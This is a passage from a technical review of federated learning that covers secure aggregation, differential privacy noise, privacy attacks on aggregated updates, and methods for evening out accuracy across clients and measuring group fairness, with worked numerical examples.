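This is the best evidence that the disparate impact of privacy is avoidable, and it covers realistic medical data. But the conditions were favourable, with hundreds of thousands of pooled images, record-level privacy, and a fairly loose ε for the headline comparison. A consortium of hospitals could plausibly get similar results if it protects privacy at the level of each patient's record and the hospitals' data are alike. Client-level privacy is much harder, because fine-tuning cannot change the m/z ratio for clients whose updates still hit the clipping limit.

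Pre-training can reduce how much a model has to learn from private data, but it does not remove the conflicts between clients' data and may even widen accuracy gaps when clients differ a lot. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) divided news articles on four topics among clients so unevenly that their mixes of topics had little in common. Large pre-trained models widened the gap between average accuracy and the worst client's accuracy. Lower learning rates smoothed training slightly but left the gap in place, so a simple tuning error seems unlikely. The study did not test privacy noise, and it used a single random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, it gives reason to doubt that Berrada and colleagues' result would carry over to very different clients.

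## What encrypted aggregation protects and what it leaves exposed

Clipping and noise harm unusual clients the most, which is a reason to consider cryptography instead. If the server can add up the updates without reading any of them, clients can send them without clipping or noise. This hides individual updates from the server, but it does not limit what can be learned from the sum or the model built from it.

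### Masks that cancel

In the usual form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, to hide their uploads. One client adds the mask to its upload and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out in the total. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 5, 8 and 3, and arithmetic wraps round at 100, as hours do at 12. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 on 70, and clients 2 and 3 on 25.

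| Client | True value | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +40, +70 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | −40, +25 | 93 |
| 3 | 3 | −70, −25 | 8 |

The uploads add up to 116, which wraps round to 16, the true sum. Each upload on its own looks random, because client 1 would be just as likely to send 15 if its value were 50. In a real system, clients mask every parameter this way. Each pair of clients shares only a short random seed, which both use to generate the same long list of masks.

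If client 3 loses its connection before uploading, the server gets 15 + 93, or 8 after wrapping, although clients 1 and 2 hold 13 between them, because the masks they shared with client 3 haven't cancelled. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) describes a remedy in which clients split their seeds into pieces beforehand and hand them out. If enough clients remain, they can rebuild the missing client's masks so that the server can remove them. But if client 3's upload was only late, the server could then unmask it. Clients therefore add a second, private mask, and the remaining clients help the server remove either a client's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

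Dropouts add a lot of computation for the server. Typically 6 to 10% of clients drop out. In a three-client example in *LightSecAgg* (2021), a single dropout makes the server regenerate four masks, each as long as the model. With 1,000 phones, of which 100 drop out, it has to regenerate about 91,000. The work of setting up the masks also grows quickly, because ten hospitals form 45 pairs but 1,000 phones form 499,500. According to *NET-SA* (2025), the server's computation in the standard protocol grows with the size of the model times the square of the number of clients. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, covers protocols in which communication grows only slightly faster than the number of clients.

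### Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation

Masking is a lightweight case of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the result. More general protocols can also compare or multiply private values, but the parties usually have to exchange many more messages.

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the server can add up the clients' encrypted updates and obtain an encryption of the total. The server must not hold the decryption key, or it could decrypt each client's update. A separate trusted party can keep the key, or the clients can share it and decrypt the total together. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) notes that shared keys require every client to take part in demanding steps, which is impractical at large scale.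 Encrypted numbers also take up more bandwidth than plain ones. Ten hospitals with good connections can probably meet these demands, but thousands of phones that keep connecting and disconnecting cannot.

### Why accuracy and client fairness barely change

FedAvg needs only a weighted sum of the clients' models. Each client can multiply its model by its number of examples before masking it, and the server can divide the sum by the total number of examples. The new shared model is then the same as it would be without encryption, apart from rounding, so if ordinary training gives one client 50% accuracy and another 95%, encrypted training does too.

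The rounding is necessary because masks work on whole numbers. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) describes the usual method, in which clients limit each value to a fixed range and round it to a grid. With 16 bits per value and 100 clients, each client has about 655 levels, so it rounds values between −1 and 1 in steps of about 0.003. A narrow range could shrink the large updates of unusual clients, much as clipping does. But encrypted aggregation alone adds no noise that grows with the range, so designers can make the range wide if they accept coarser rounding or use a few more bits.

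Encryption can still affect fairness indirectly. Clients with slow devices may fail to finish a heavier protocol, and the model then learns less from them. The server also loses the ability to compare individual updates. It can no longer take their median or group similar clients by their updates, unless the clients run a more complex protocol. (Such protocols can also check fairness between demographic groups without exposing anyone's data.)

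### What the sum and the finished model reveal

Encryption protects individual uploads. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested membership inference on single uploads from clients training on small colour photos. When the attacker judged that a photo was in the training set, it was right 70% of the time with plain FedAvg and 50% with secure aggregation, which is no better than chance.

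Encrypted aggregation doesn't protect the finished model, which is practically the same as it would be without encryption. Anyone who can query or download it can therefore run the same attacks. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes one such attack on a study that pools immune-cell data from several institutions and publishes a compact summary of the main patterns. The attacker measures how well the summary reconstructs a particular donor's data. Data from donors included in the study tends to fit the summary better than data from outsiders. Masking the messages used to produce the summary doesn't change how well each person's data fits it.

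The server also sees the sum in every round. In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) ran a worst-case test of whether other clients' updates hide each individual one as noise would, as many researchers had assumed. The server knows that a client sent one of two candidate updates and must decide which from the sum alone. They trained small models on census records and handwritten digits, dividing the data evenly at random among 100 clients, of which 60 to 90 took part. To learn how the other clients' updates typically vary, the server simulated 25,000 of them. It then picked the two candidates that were easiest to tell apart.

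After a single round, the server's false positive and false negative rates could both be as low as 0.5%. Secure aggregation failed to provide differential privacy even at ε = 7 and δ = 0.1, a δ already far too large to be useful. Raising the number of clients from 60 to 90 helped only marginally.

The cause is the number of parameters. The other clients' updates obscure each parameter a little, but the server can combine the evidence from all of them. Let d be the number of parameters, n the number of other clients, and Δ the distance between the two candidates, measured in units of the spread that the other clients create. If updates can point in any direction up to a given length, then in the worst case

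Δ ≥ 2√(d/n)

At Δ = 1, the server's best guess is still wrong about 31% of the time. Keeping Δ that low requires at least 4d other clients, which is 840 for the 210-parameter census model and four million for a model with a million parameters.

Ngo and colleagues were auditing the guarantee, and a real attacker would rarely have only two known updates to choose between. But they tested only the first round, and an attacker who watches many rounds sees more. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that a server that follows the protocol and only observes can often trace confidential information back to a particular client.

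Secure aggregation hides unusual clients least well, and these clients also lose the most accuracy under clipping and noise. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) discusses an example with four clients in which only client 4's update changes the last quarter of the parameters. The other three contribute zeros there, so the sum reveals that part of client 4's update exactly. This could happen to a phone whose owner types words that nobody else in the round uses. The paper proves that the sum can be differentially private without added noise only if no single record can push the model in a direction that the other records don't already cover. Large neural networks usually have more parameters than there are training records, so this condition almost never holds.

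A server that doesn't follow the protocol can do more damage. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that a malicious server can bypass the protection no matter how many clients take part, for instance by sending them different versions of the model. If it manipulates the models of every client except its target so that their updates become zero, the sum is the target's update.

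### Why "encryption is fairer than noise" misleads

Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, conclude that homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation balance privacy and fairness better than differential privacy, particularly when clients' data differ. They trained models on digits, clothing, brain scans and card transactions, using Li and colleagues' fairness objective with 50 clients, five of which took part in each round. Accuracy fell less under encryption than under the noise added for differential privacy, and the gaps between clients were smaller.

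The result is unsurprising, because encryption controls who sees the uploads but leaves the model as it would have been without any protection. Noise limits what any observer can infer from the output. An encrypted system without noise has no finite ε against people who use the finished model, so the comparison would be fair only if the server were the sole threat.

The experiment's setup also disadvantaged the methods that add noise. Wasif and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings on a model without privacy or fairness measures, then used them for every method. Tory and colleagues showed with their intrusion detector that this can make noise look far more harmful than it has to be. In some runs on the brain scans, server-side noise overwhelmed the updates and training diverged. Each round also included only five clients, which is very few to average noise over.

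Enough noise can stop attacks that encryption cannot. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports attacks on models trained on genomic data. With ε = 200, the stronger attack identified 31% of the training members while wrongly flagging at most 1% of non-members. With more noise (ε = 10), it identified none at that error rate. The percentages are all multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests a small test, so a few members could still be at risk at ε = 10.

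### Sharing out the noise under encryption

Combining secure aggregation with noise recovers much of the accuracy lost when clients don't trust the server. A trusted server can add noise with standard deviation σ to the sum of n clients' updates, which leaves noise of σ/n in the average. If each client instead adds noise of σ to its own update, the average has noise of σ/√n. Under secure aggregation, each client needs to add only σ/√n, because the server sees only the sum. The sum then has noise of σ and the average has σ/n, as with a trusted server. With 100 clients, that is σ/100 instead of σ/10.

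| Method, with 100 clients | Server reads one upload | Server studies the sum | User studies the model | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | prevented | no formal limit | no formal limit | none |
| Server adds noise | possible | possible | limited by ε | σ/100 |
| Each client adds full noise | limited by ε | limited by ε | limited by ε | σ/10 |
| Clients share out noise under secure aggregation | prevented | limited by ε | limited by ε | σ/100 |

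The table assumes that the server follows the protocol.

Kairouz and colleagues built such a system. Because masks need whole numbers, clients round their updates at random (42.3 becomes 43 with 30% probability and 42 otherwise) and add whole-number noise. They tested it with client-level privacy on handwriting from 3,400 writers and text from 342,477 Stack Overflow users. With 16 bits per value, it was about as accurate as training in which a trusted server adds the noise. With 12 bits, most runs training a model to predict a post's tags failed to converge. Strong privacy still required many clients. With 1,000 per round, a noise multiplier of 0.5 gave an ε of about 10, and 0.3 gave about 234.

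Small groups of unusual clients gain as much from shared noise as everyone else. When each client adds full noise, the signal-to-noise ratio of m similar clients falls from m/z to m/(z√n), so with n = 100 clients the group would need ten times as many members to reach the same ratio. Sharing the noise restores m/z but does not reduce the bias from clipping. These experiments also weighted clients equally regardless of data size, which gives small clients more influence than they have in ordinary FedAvg.

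The guarantee depends on clients adding their shares of the noise. If 10% of them drop out, the noise in the sum falls to √0.9, or about 95%, of its intended level, and the privacy loss per round rises by roughly 5%. The server can add the missing noise before releasing the model, but it has already seen the less noisy sum. Clients can avoid this by adding a little more noise from the start, which slightly reduces accuracy.

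Collusion has the same effect, because the server can subtract the noise of any client that reveals its share. If half of the clients reveal theirs, the remaining noise is 71% of the original and the privacy loss per round rises by about 41%. Secure aggregation protocols commonly assume that no more than half of the clients collude. A malicious server that fills a round with fake clients could remove nearly all the noise.

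The privacy guarantee that ε describes may also be weaker against the server than against outsiders. Part of the guarantee usually comes from choosing clients at random and keeping the choice secret, but the server normally knows which clients took part. The ε values that Kairouz and colleagues report therefore apply to people who receive the model, not to the server that runs the training.

When only a few hospitals take part, the benefits are smaller and the risks larger. If five clients split the noise between them, the total is only √5, or about 2.2, times lower than if each added the full amount, and one dropout removes a fifth of its variance. Vasanthi, Darshne and colleagues (2026), in *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI*, combined noise with secure aggregation for five simulated hospitals and reported no loss of performance. They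 created the hospitals by dividing one public set of 5,712 images, so this is weak evidence about real hospitals, whose scanners and patients differ. If four of five real hospitals colluded with the server, they could subtract their own updates and noise from the sum, leaving the fifth hospital's update protected only by its own share of the noise.

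## Methods that even out accuracy across clients, and what they cost

To even out accuracy across clients, designers have to change the clients' training objective or how the server combines their updates. Encrypting the updates doesn't help with this. Several methods even out accuracy well on some data, sometimes without lowering the average. But most of them give individual clients more influence over the model or reveal more about each client to the server, and either change makes privacy harder to protect.

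### Raising losses to a power

The objective that Li and colleagues tested on vehicle sensors is called q-FFL, short for q-fair federated learning. It raises each client's loss to a power:

f_q(w) = Σₖ pₖ/(q + 1) · Fₖ(w)^(q+1)

Here pₖ is the client's ordinary weight, usually its share of the data. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which sets the direction of training:

∇f_q(w) = Σₖ pₖ · Fₖ(w)^q · ∇Fₖ(w)

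Each client's gradient counts in proportion to the client's loss raised to the power q. If two clients hold equal amounts of data and the model's loss is 0.2 on one and 0.8 on the other, the second client's gradient counts 4^q times as much as the first's.

| q | Weight of the client with loss 0.2 | Weight of the client with loss 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 6% | 94% |
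| 5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The weights change as the model improves. If q is 2 and the second client's loss falls to 0.4, its weight drops from 94% to 80%.

Clients can't simply run FedAvg on this objective, because a loss raised to a power is no longer an average over examples. Li and colleagues therefore designed q-FedAvg. Each client trains on its ordinary loss and obtains an update Δₖ. It multiplies the update by Fₖ^q, using its loss at the start of the round, and also computes a number that controls the step size:

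hₖ = q · Fₖ^(q−1) · ‖L·Δₖ‖² + L · Fₖ^q

The constant L is the inverse of a learning rate that engineers tune once, at q = 0. The server then adds up what it receives:

w ← w + Σₖ L · Fₖ^q · Δₖ / Σₖ hₖ

When q is zero, hₖ equals L for every client and the rule reduces to plain averaging. When q is larger, the first term of hₖ shortens the step, because raising the loss to a power can make it change more sharply. Engineers can therefore try several values of q without retuning the learning rate each time.

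### Training for the worst mixture

The agnostic federated learning of Mohri and colleagues goes further. It looks for the model whose loss is lowest on the worst possible mixture of clients:

min over w, max over λ, of Σₖ λₖ · Fₖ(w)

The weights λₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. The server repeatedly improves the model for the current weights, then adds to each weight an amount proportional to that client's loss and adjusts all the weights so that they again sum to 1. Suppose two clients start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 0.8, and the step size is 0.5. Their weights become 35% and 65% after one update, 20% and 80% after two, and 5% and 95% after three. After the fourth, the second client has all the weight.

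Mohri and colleagues prove that agnostic training can beat ordinary training for the worst client even with unlimited data. In their example, every record has the same input, and the model only predicts the probability that the answer is "yes". The answer is always yes at client 1 and yes half the time at client 2. The model predicts the average, 75%, after ordinary training and 50% after agnostic training. The table gives the loss in each case, using natural logarithms.

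| | Model states 75% | Model states 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Client 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The second model performs equally well for both clients, but it raises client 1's loss by 0.41 to lower client 2's by 0.14. Tuning can't remove this trade-off, because the clients need different answers to the same question.

Putting heavy weight on small clients can also cause overfitting. The theory bounds the gap between training loss and loss on new data by a term that grows with √(Σₖ λₖ²/nₖ), where λₖ is client k's weight and nₖ is the number of examples it holds. With 10,000 examples in total and weights in proportion to data, this quantity is 0.01. With all the weight on a client holding 200 examples, it is 0.07, so the model may fit that client's training data but do poorly on its new data. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021)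 notes that phones typically hold only a few hundred examples each, and applies the worst-case weights to groups of phones rather than to individual phones. Researchers still plan for an unknown mixture, for instance in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026).

### A personal model tied to the shared one

*Ditto* (2020) gives up on finding one model for everybody. Clients train a shared model w in the usual way, and each also trains a personal model vₖ on its own data:

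min over vₖ of Fₖ(vₖ) + (μ/2) · ‖vₖ − w‖²

The second term penalises distance from the shared model, with strength μ. At μ = 0 the client trains alone, and as μ grows its personal model approaches the shared one. In the averaging example of the first section, local training moved the smallest client's parameter to −4.0, while the shared value was 1.1. If that client's loss is ½(v + 4)², its personal value is −4.0 at μ = 0, −1.45 at μ = 1 and 0.64 at μ = 10.

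Personal models avoid the conflict in Mohri and colleagues' example. Client 1's model can predict 100% and have no loss, while client 2's predicts 50% and has the same loss as under agnostic training. In image tests, Ditto was at least as accurate as other personalisation methods, and its accuracy varied slightly less across clients. But a client with little data has little to personalise with, and a new client with no data gets only the shared model.

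A personal model can stay on the device that trained it, so only the shared model needs noise. Later work on private personalisation builds on this.

### What the gains cost

Li and colleagues reported that q-FFL cut the variance of accuracy across clients by 45% on average over four datasets. Average accuracy stayed roughly the same on three of them. On the fourth, a synthetic one, it fell from 80.8% to 79.0%, while accuracy for the worst tenth of clients rose from 18.8% to 31.1%.

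The gain on the Shakespeare text is doubtful. The variance fell from 82 to 54 with q = 0.001, but at that q a client with four times the loss of another gets only 0.14% more weight, so reweighting can hardly have caused the drop. The variance also differed between runs by more than the reported improvement.

The trade-off was clearest when three clients each held pictures of one type of garment. Compared with ordinary training, the larger of two tested values of q raised accuracy on shirts from 66.0% to 74.7%, but lowered it on pullovers from 84.5% to 77.9% and on T-shirts from 85.9% to 78.7%. Average accuracy fell from 78.8% to 77.1%. Agnostic training directly optimises for the worst client, but it reached only 71.4% on shirts, and its results varied more between runs.

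A simpler method is to weight every client equally, however much data it holds. Li and colleagues found that this tended to even out accuracy better than q-FFL on training data, but less well on test data. They suggest that fixed equal weights make the model overfit clients with very few examples, whereas q-FFL reduces a client's weight once its loss is low.

Later tests on medical records were less favourable. Zhang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare*, compared the methods on four datasets that they divided among simulated hospitals. The table lists overall accuracy, then the worst hospital's accuracy, with the most similar hospitals at the top.

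| Data | FedAvg | Agnostic | q-FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal heart traces | 96.8 / 95.3 | 95.0 / 94.2 | 94.7 / 93.0 |
| Prostate cancer | 80.7 / 79.1 | 79.5 / 77.4 | 80.3 / 79.2 |
| COVID-19 | 64.4 / 62.9 | 62.8 / 62.2 | 63.1 / 62.2 |
| Seriously ill adults | 65.6 / 54.3 | 65.6 / 62.9 | 64.4 / 64.0 |

In the bottom row, both methods raised the worst hospital's accuracy by more than eight points with little or no loss in average accuracy. That dataset has only 1,000 patients, so the exact figures are uncertain. The COVID-19 results are more worrying. Both methods made accuracy more even, but the worst hospital's accuracy was slightly lower than with FedAvg. The gap narrowed because the better-served patients lost more accuracy than the others, so a measure of spread alone would show an improvement.

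*FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) addresses this with a stricter definition of fairness, which compares the variance of two models only if the average loss of each is within a fixed tolerance of the best achievable. It also shows that when all clients' data come from the same distribution, penalties for uneven loss leave the best model unchanged on average. Fairness methods then have nothing to correct, which fits the poor results on the fetal data.

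### When accuracy and fairness improve together

A fairness method can lower the average loss only if FedAvg has not already minimised it. FedAvg often fails to minimise it because clients' updates conflict, local training makes their models drift further apart, and training stops after a limited number of rounds. A method that reduces the conflict between clients can therefore help both the average client and the worst one. Test accuracy can also rise because the model generalises better, even if its training loss does not fall.

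FairGrad, the method of Kharaghani and colleagues, penalises disagreement between clients' gradients:

J(w) = F(w) + (γ/2n) · Σₖ ‖∇Fₖ(w) − ∇F(w)‖²

F is the average loss of the n clients and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Each client receives the model and the previous round's average gradient, and trains to lower its own loss while keeping its gradient close to that average. It then uploads its new model and its gradient. The variant FairGrad* uses the current round's average, which is more exact but needs more communication.

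The researchers divided colour photos of ten kinds of object (the CIFAR-10 dataset) among 50 clients. In the most uneven division, average accuracy rose from 90.3% with FedAvg to 92.2% with FairGrad, and the variance across clients fell by 37%. In the two milder divisions, accuracy rose by 1.8 and 3.2 points and the variance fell by 26% and 17%. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, FairGrad raised average accuracy by three points in the most uneven division, but the variance also rose slightly. With 100 clients and photos in 100 classes, agnostic training scored 57.5% against FedAvg's 67.0%, and its variance was more than five times higher. All clients took part in every round, so these results may not carry over to phones.

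FairGrad cannot remove every conflict between clients. Suppose two clients have losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². Their gradients differ by 2 for every w, so FairGrad's penalty is constant and has no effect on training.

*CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) changes the averaging step instead of the objective. The server looks for an update that moves the model at least partly in the direction of each participating client's own update. In an example with two parameters, client A holds 90% of the data and sends the update (4, 3), while client B holds 10% and sends (−4, 3). The weighted average is (3.2, 3). Multiplying it entry by entry with B's update and adding the results gives −12.8 + 9 = −3.8. The negative result means the averaged update works against B and will probably raise its loss.

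CRAFT scales each client's update to length 1, giving (0.8, 0.6) for A and (−0.8, 0.6) for B. It then requires the new update g to score 0.9 with A and 0.1 with B, in line with their data:

0.8·g₁ + 0.6·g₂ = 0.9
−0.8·g₁ + 0.6·g₂ = 0.1

The solution is about (0.5, 0.83), which helps both clients. The update now mostly changes the second parameter, where the clients agree. A real network has far more parameters than clients, so many updates would meet the conditions. For each layer separately, CRAFT chooses the one closest to the previous round's direction.

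Wang and colleagues tested it with 1,000 clients and very uneven data. The table shows average accuracy and accuracy for the worst tenth of clients.

| Method | Handwriting: average | Handwriting: worst tenth | Photos: average | Photos: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 57.0% | 30.5% | 35.6% | 1.5% |
| q-FedAvg | 55.5% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 1.9% |
| Agnostic | 54.8% | 30.1% | 29.4% | 0.0% |
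| FedAvg with momentum | 65.5% | 40.8% | 46.3% | 4.0% |
| CRAFT | 70.6% | 47.4% | 80.6% | 47.9% |

These gains are large partly because FedAvg did so badly, reaching only 35.6% accuracy on the photos after 500 rounds. On handwriting, about three-fifths of CRAFT's gain came from adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous round's direction and is not designed to improve fairness. With 10 clients per round instead of 100, CRAFT reached 41.7% accuracy on the photos, against 26.0% for FedAvg.

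CRAFT protects only the clients in the current round, and only approximately, since its conditions describe small steps. If two clients send exactly opposite updates, no update can satisfy both. CRAFT also works well with personalisation: using it instead of averaging inside Ditto raised average accuracy by a relative 6% on photos in ten classes and 32% on photos in 100 classes.

### Why reweighting needs more noise

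Methods that shift weight towards clients with low accuracy also let those clients move the model further. With n equally weighted clients and a clipping limit C, one client can move the average by up to C/n. A client with weight α can move it by up to αC, so the noise that hides its participation has to grow in proportion to α.

Suppose 99 of 100 clients have a loss of 0.2, one has a loss of 0.8, and all send updates of the same length. With q = 1, the high-loss client's weight is 3.9% instead of 1%, so the average needs about four times as much noise for the same privacy budget. With q = 2 its weight is 14%, and with q = 5 it is 91%. Agnostic training can give one client all the weight, so the noise must be 100 times larger than with equal weights, and adding more clients no longer reduces it. A privacy guarantee has to hold for any data a client might have, so designers must set the noise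 for the largest weight the method allows, even if no client ever receives it.

The extra noise cancels much of the benefit. Before reweighting, a group of m similar, unusual clients that reach the clipping limit has a signal-to-noise ratio of m/z, where z is the noise multiplier. Reweighting multiplies their signal and the noise by the same factor, so the ratio stays at m/z. These clients still gain relative to the majority, because the majority's updates no longer outweigh theirs. But the majority's signal becomes weaker relative to the noise, by a factor of 4 at q = 1 and 16 at q = 2 in this example.

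Clipping the updates after reweighting keeps the noise down but can undo the reweighting. At q = 1, the ordinary clients' weighted updates have length 0.2 and the unusual client's has length 0.8. A limit of 0.2 cuts them all to the same length, and the method becomes FedAvg with equal weights. A limit of 0.8 preserves the difference but requires four times as much noise.

Record-level privacy has the same problem in a milder form. In a proof about generalisation, Mohri and colleagues show that changing one record at client k changes the weighted loss by at most λₖM/nₖ, where λₖ is the client's weight, nₖ is its number of records and M is the largest possible loss on one record. If a hospital holds 200 of a consortium's 10,000 records, weighting clients by their number of records makes this bound M/10,000. If agnostic training puts all the weight on that hospital, the bound is 50 times larger,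 at M/200.

Designers can limit the added noise by capping the weights. If no client may count for more than five times its equal share, the noise grows at most fivefold. Weighting large groups instead of individual clients also helps. With 100,000 phones, if one group of 1,000 received all the weight, each phone in it would have a thousandth of the total. The noise would still be 100 times that of equal weighting, but far less than if one phone had all the weight. The method would then even out accuracy between groups, but could miss a phone with poor accuracy within a group.

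### What the server learns about each client

Fairness methods often need information that ordinary FedAvg does not. In the method that Zhang and colleagues propose for hospitals, each client sends its loss to the server, and the server uses the loss to set that client's weight. They rely on federated learning itself for privacy and add no protection for the losses.

The loss a client uploads is a single number, but it can reveal a good deal about the client's data. Models tend to have lower loss on records they trained on, and membership inference attacks often use this to guess whether a record was in the training data. If a client has only one record, the loss it uploads is the loss on that record, so an attacker can use it directly. If a client has more, a server that already knew every record but one could work out the loss on the last. A loss that stays high over many rounds also shows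 that a client's data are unusual, which for a hospital might point to an unusual mix of patients.

The privacy risk depends on the method. In q-FedAvg, the server needs only two sums across clients, so secure aggregation can hide each client's loss. FairGrad's server also needs only sums, but each client uploads two vectors instead of one. If both vectors have the same clipping limit, protecting them together takes about 1.4 times as much noise on each as protecting one alone. CRAFT's server needs each client's separate update, so it cannot use ordinary secure aggregation.

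Agnostic training requires knowing which client is doing worst, which is the kind of information client-level privacy is meant to hide. If losses lie between 0 and 1, hiding a single client's loss with a noise multiplier of 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the server could barely distinguish a loss of 0.2 from one of 0.8. Repeating the measurement would help, but each repetition uses more of the privacy budget.

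### Unequal privacy risk

Privacy can also vary across clients. A model is more likely to memorise data that only a few clients hold, so fitting those clients better may expose them more. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) used membership inference to show that group fairness constraints could reduce the privacy of the people they cover. That evidence concerns demographic groups, but the same could happen to clients. Membership inference exploits the sort of overfitting that Li and colleagues saw when they weighted small clients equally.

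Differential privacy gives every client the same upper limit on risk, but clients' actual risks can still differ below that limit. Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki (2025), in *FinP*, treat this difference as a kind of unfairness and try to reduce it. They study source inference, in which the server takes a record that it knows was in the training data and tries to identify the client that held it. The server tests each client's uploaded model on that record and picks the client whose model has the lowest loss. Unusual clients are easier to identify because their models overfit more.

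FinP intervenes in two places. Each client estimates how sharply its loss rises when its parameters change slightly, which is a sign of overfitting, and sends the server two numbers that describe this. The server turns them into a score ρₖ between 0 and 1, based on how far the client differs from the others. In the next round, clients with high scores train under a stronger penalty that favours smoother models. The server also gives them less weight in the average:

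αₖ = (1 − ρₖ) / Σⱼ (1 − ρⱼ)

The strongest results came from colour photos divided among ten clients. The attack's success rate fell from 30.9% to 10.1%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The gap between the most and least exposed clients narrowed from 28 percentage points to 12. The shared model's accuracy rose slightly, from 77.6% to 78.5%, possibly because less overfitting also helped the model generalise.

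The other two datasets gave weaker results. On movement data from 30 people's phones, FinP left the attack's success rate at 19.3% and lowered accuracy by about one point. On handwriting from ten writers, the strongest setting lowered the attack's success rate from 39.3% to 30.7%, but it also lowered accuracy by five points and increased the spread of risk relative to its average by a third. A milder setting lowered accuracy by less than one point, but reduced the attack's success rate by only about two points.

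Zhao and colleagues also report that differential privacy worked worse than FinP on the movement data, where it cut accuracy from 77% to 45.1%, 42.3% and 44.7% at ε values of 99, 32 and 12. Accuracy did not fall steadily as they added noise, and the private runs used a different training algorithm, so poor tuning may explain much of the loss.

FinP provides no formal guarantee, so a better attack could succeed where this one failed. It assumes that clients report honestly and the server follows the protocol, and it is not designed to stop attacks that reconstruct training data or infer general properties of a client's data. Secure aggregation would block this attack more directly, because the server could no longer test each client's model separately.

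FinP's weights can also work against client fairness. A client that differs most from the others on both numbers has a score of 1, so its weight in the average is zero. Zhao and colleagues found that the two numbers rank clients almost identically, so this is likely to happen often. That client then contributes nothing to the shared model in that round, whereas q-FFL would give it more weight if its loss were high. The accuracy figures are for the shared model as a whole, so they do not show whether the clients with better protection also got a worse model.

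## Measuring group unfairness when sensitive data are hidden

A server can even out accuracy across clients using little more than each client's loss. Treating men and women alike requires someone to know each person's sex, which clients often want to keep private. Suppose several banks want to check whether their shared loan model satisfies demographic parity. They need the numbers of men approved, men rejected, women approved and women rejected. Equalised odds requires eight totals, because each of these four is split by whether the applicant would have repaid. The server can't calculate these totals from the model's updates, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates anyway.

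Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, but EU data protection law limits how much personal data they may collect.

How much the totals reveal depends on the client. A bank's total covers thousands of customers, but a phone usually belongs to one person, so its count of women is 0 or 1. *Privacy-Preserving Orthogonal Aggregation for Guaranteeing Gender Fairness in Federated Recommendation* (2024) argues that two recommendation systems add too little random noise to hide this 0 or 1 when users upload it. If the noise is usually smaller than 0.2, for instance, an upload of 0.93 almost certainly means 1. If the phone adds fresh noise in every round, the server can also average the uploads, and averaging 100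 of them reduces the noise by a factor of ten.

Even the result of a fairness check can reveal sensitive data. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022) describes an attack that uses a model's known fairness to correct guesses about its training data, and needs only to query the model. Suppose an attacker knows that the training data cover five men and five women, and that the model approves six of the ten. If the model satisfies demographic parity exactly, it approves three men and three women. An attacker who had guessed that five of the six were men would then change the two guesses they were least sure of.

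### Fair clients, unfair total

Each bank can measure the gap between groups among its own customers without sharing any data, but these local gaps don't determine the gap across all banks.

| | Women | Men | Share who would repay, both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 800 | 200 | 30% |
| Bank 2 | 200 | 800 | 70% |

A perfect model approves exactly the people who would repay. It approves men and women at the same rate within each bank, so both local gaps are zero. Across both banks, however, it approves 380 of the 1,000 women and 620 of the 1,000 men, a global gap of 24 percentage points.

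Closing that gap lowers accuracy. To satisfy global parity alone, the model must make at least 240 wrong decisions out of 2,000 (12%), for example by approving 240 women who would not repay. To satisfy local parity as well, each bank must approve men and women at the same rate. The global gap is then 0.6 times the difference between the two banks' approval rates, so both banks need the same rate. Any common rate between 30% and 70% results in 400 wrong decisions (20%).

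Hamman and Dutta work out when the two kinds of fairness disagree. They measure unfairness by mutual information, the number of bits that the model's decision reveals about a person's sex. It is 0 if the decision reveals nothing and, with equal numbers of men and women, 1 if it reveals everything. Three quantities, none of them negative, make up the two kinds of unfairness:

global disparity = unique + redundant
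local disparity = unique + masked

Unique disparity is bias that shows up both within clients and in the total, as when a model favours men at every client. Redundant disparity arises when the client and the decision carry the same information about sex. The two banks have only redundant disparity, about 0.04 bits, because bank 1's customers are more likely to be women and less likely to be approved than bank 2's. Masked disparity comes from biases that cancel in the total, as when one client favours men and another favours women.

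Removing all local disparity still leaves the redundant part of global disparity. Local fairness guarantees global fairness if every client has the same mix of men and women, but otherwise it may not. Global fairness also does not rule out the masked part of local disparity.

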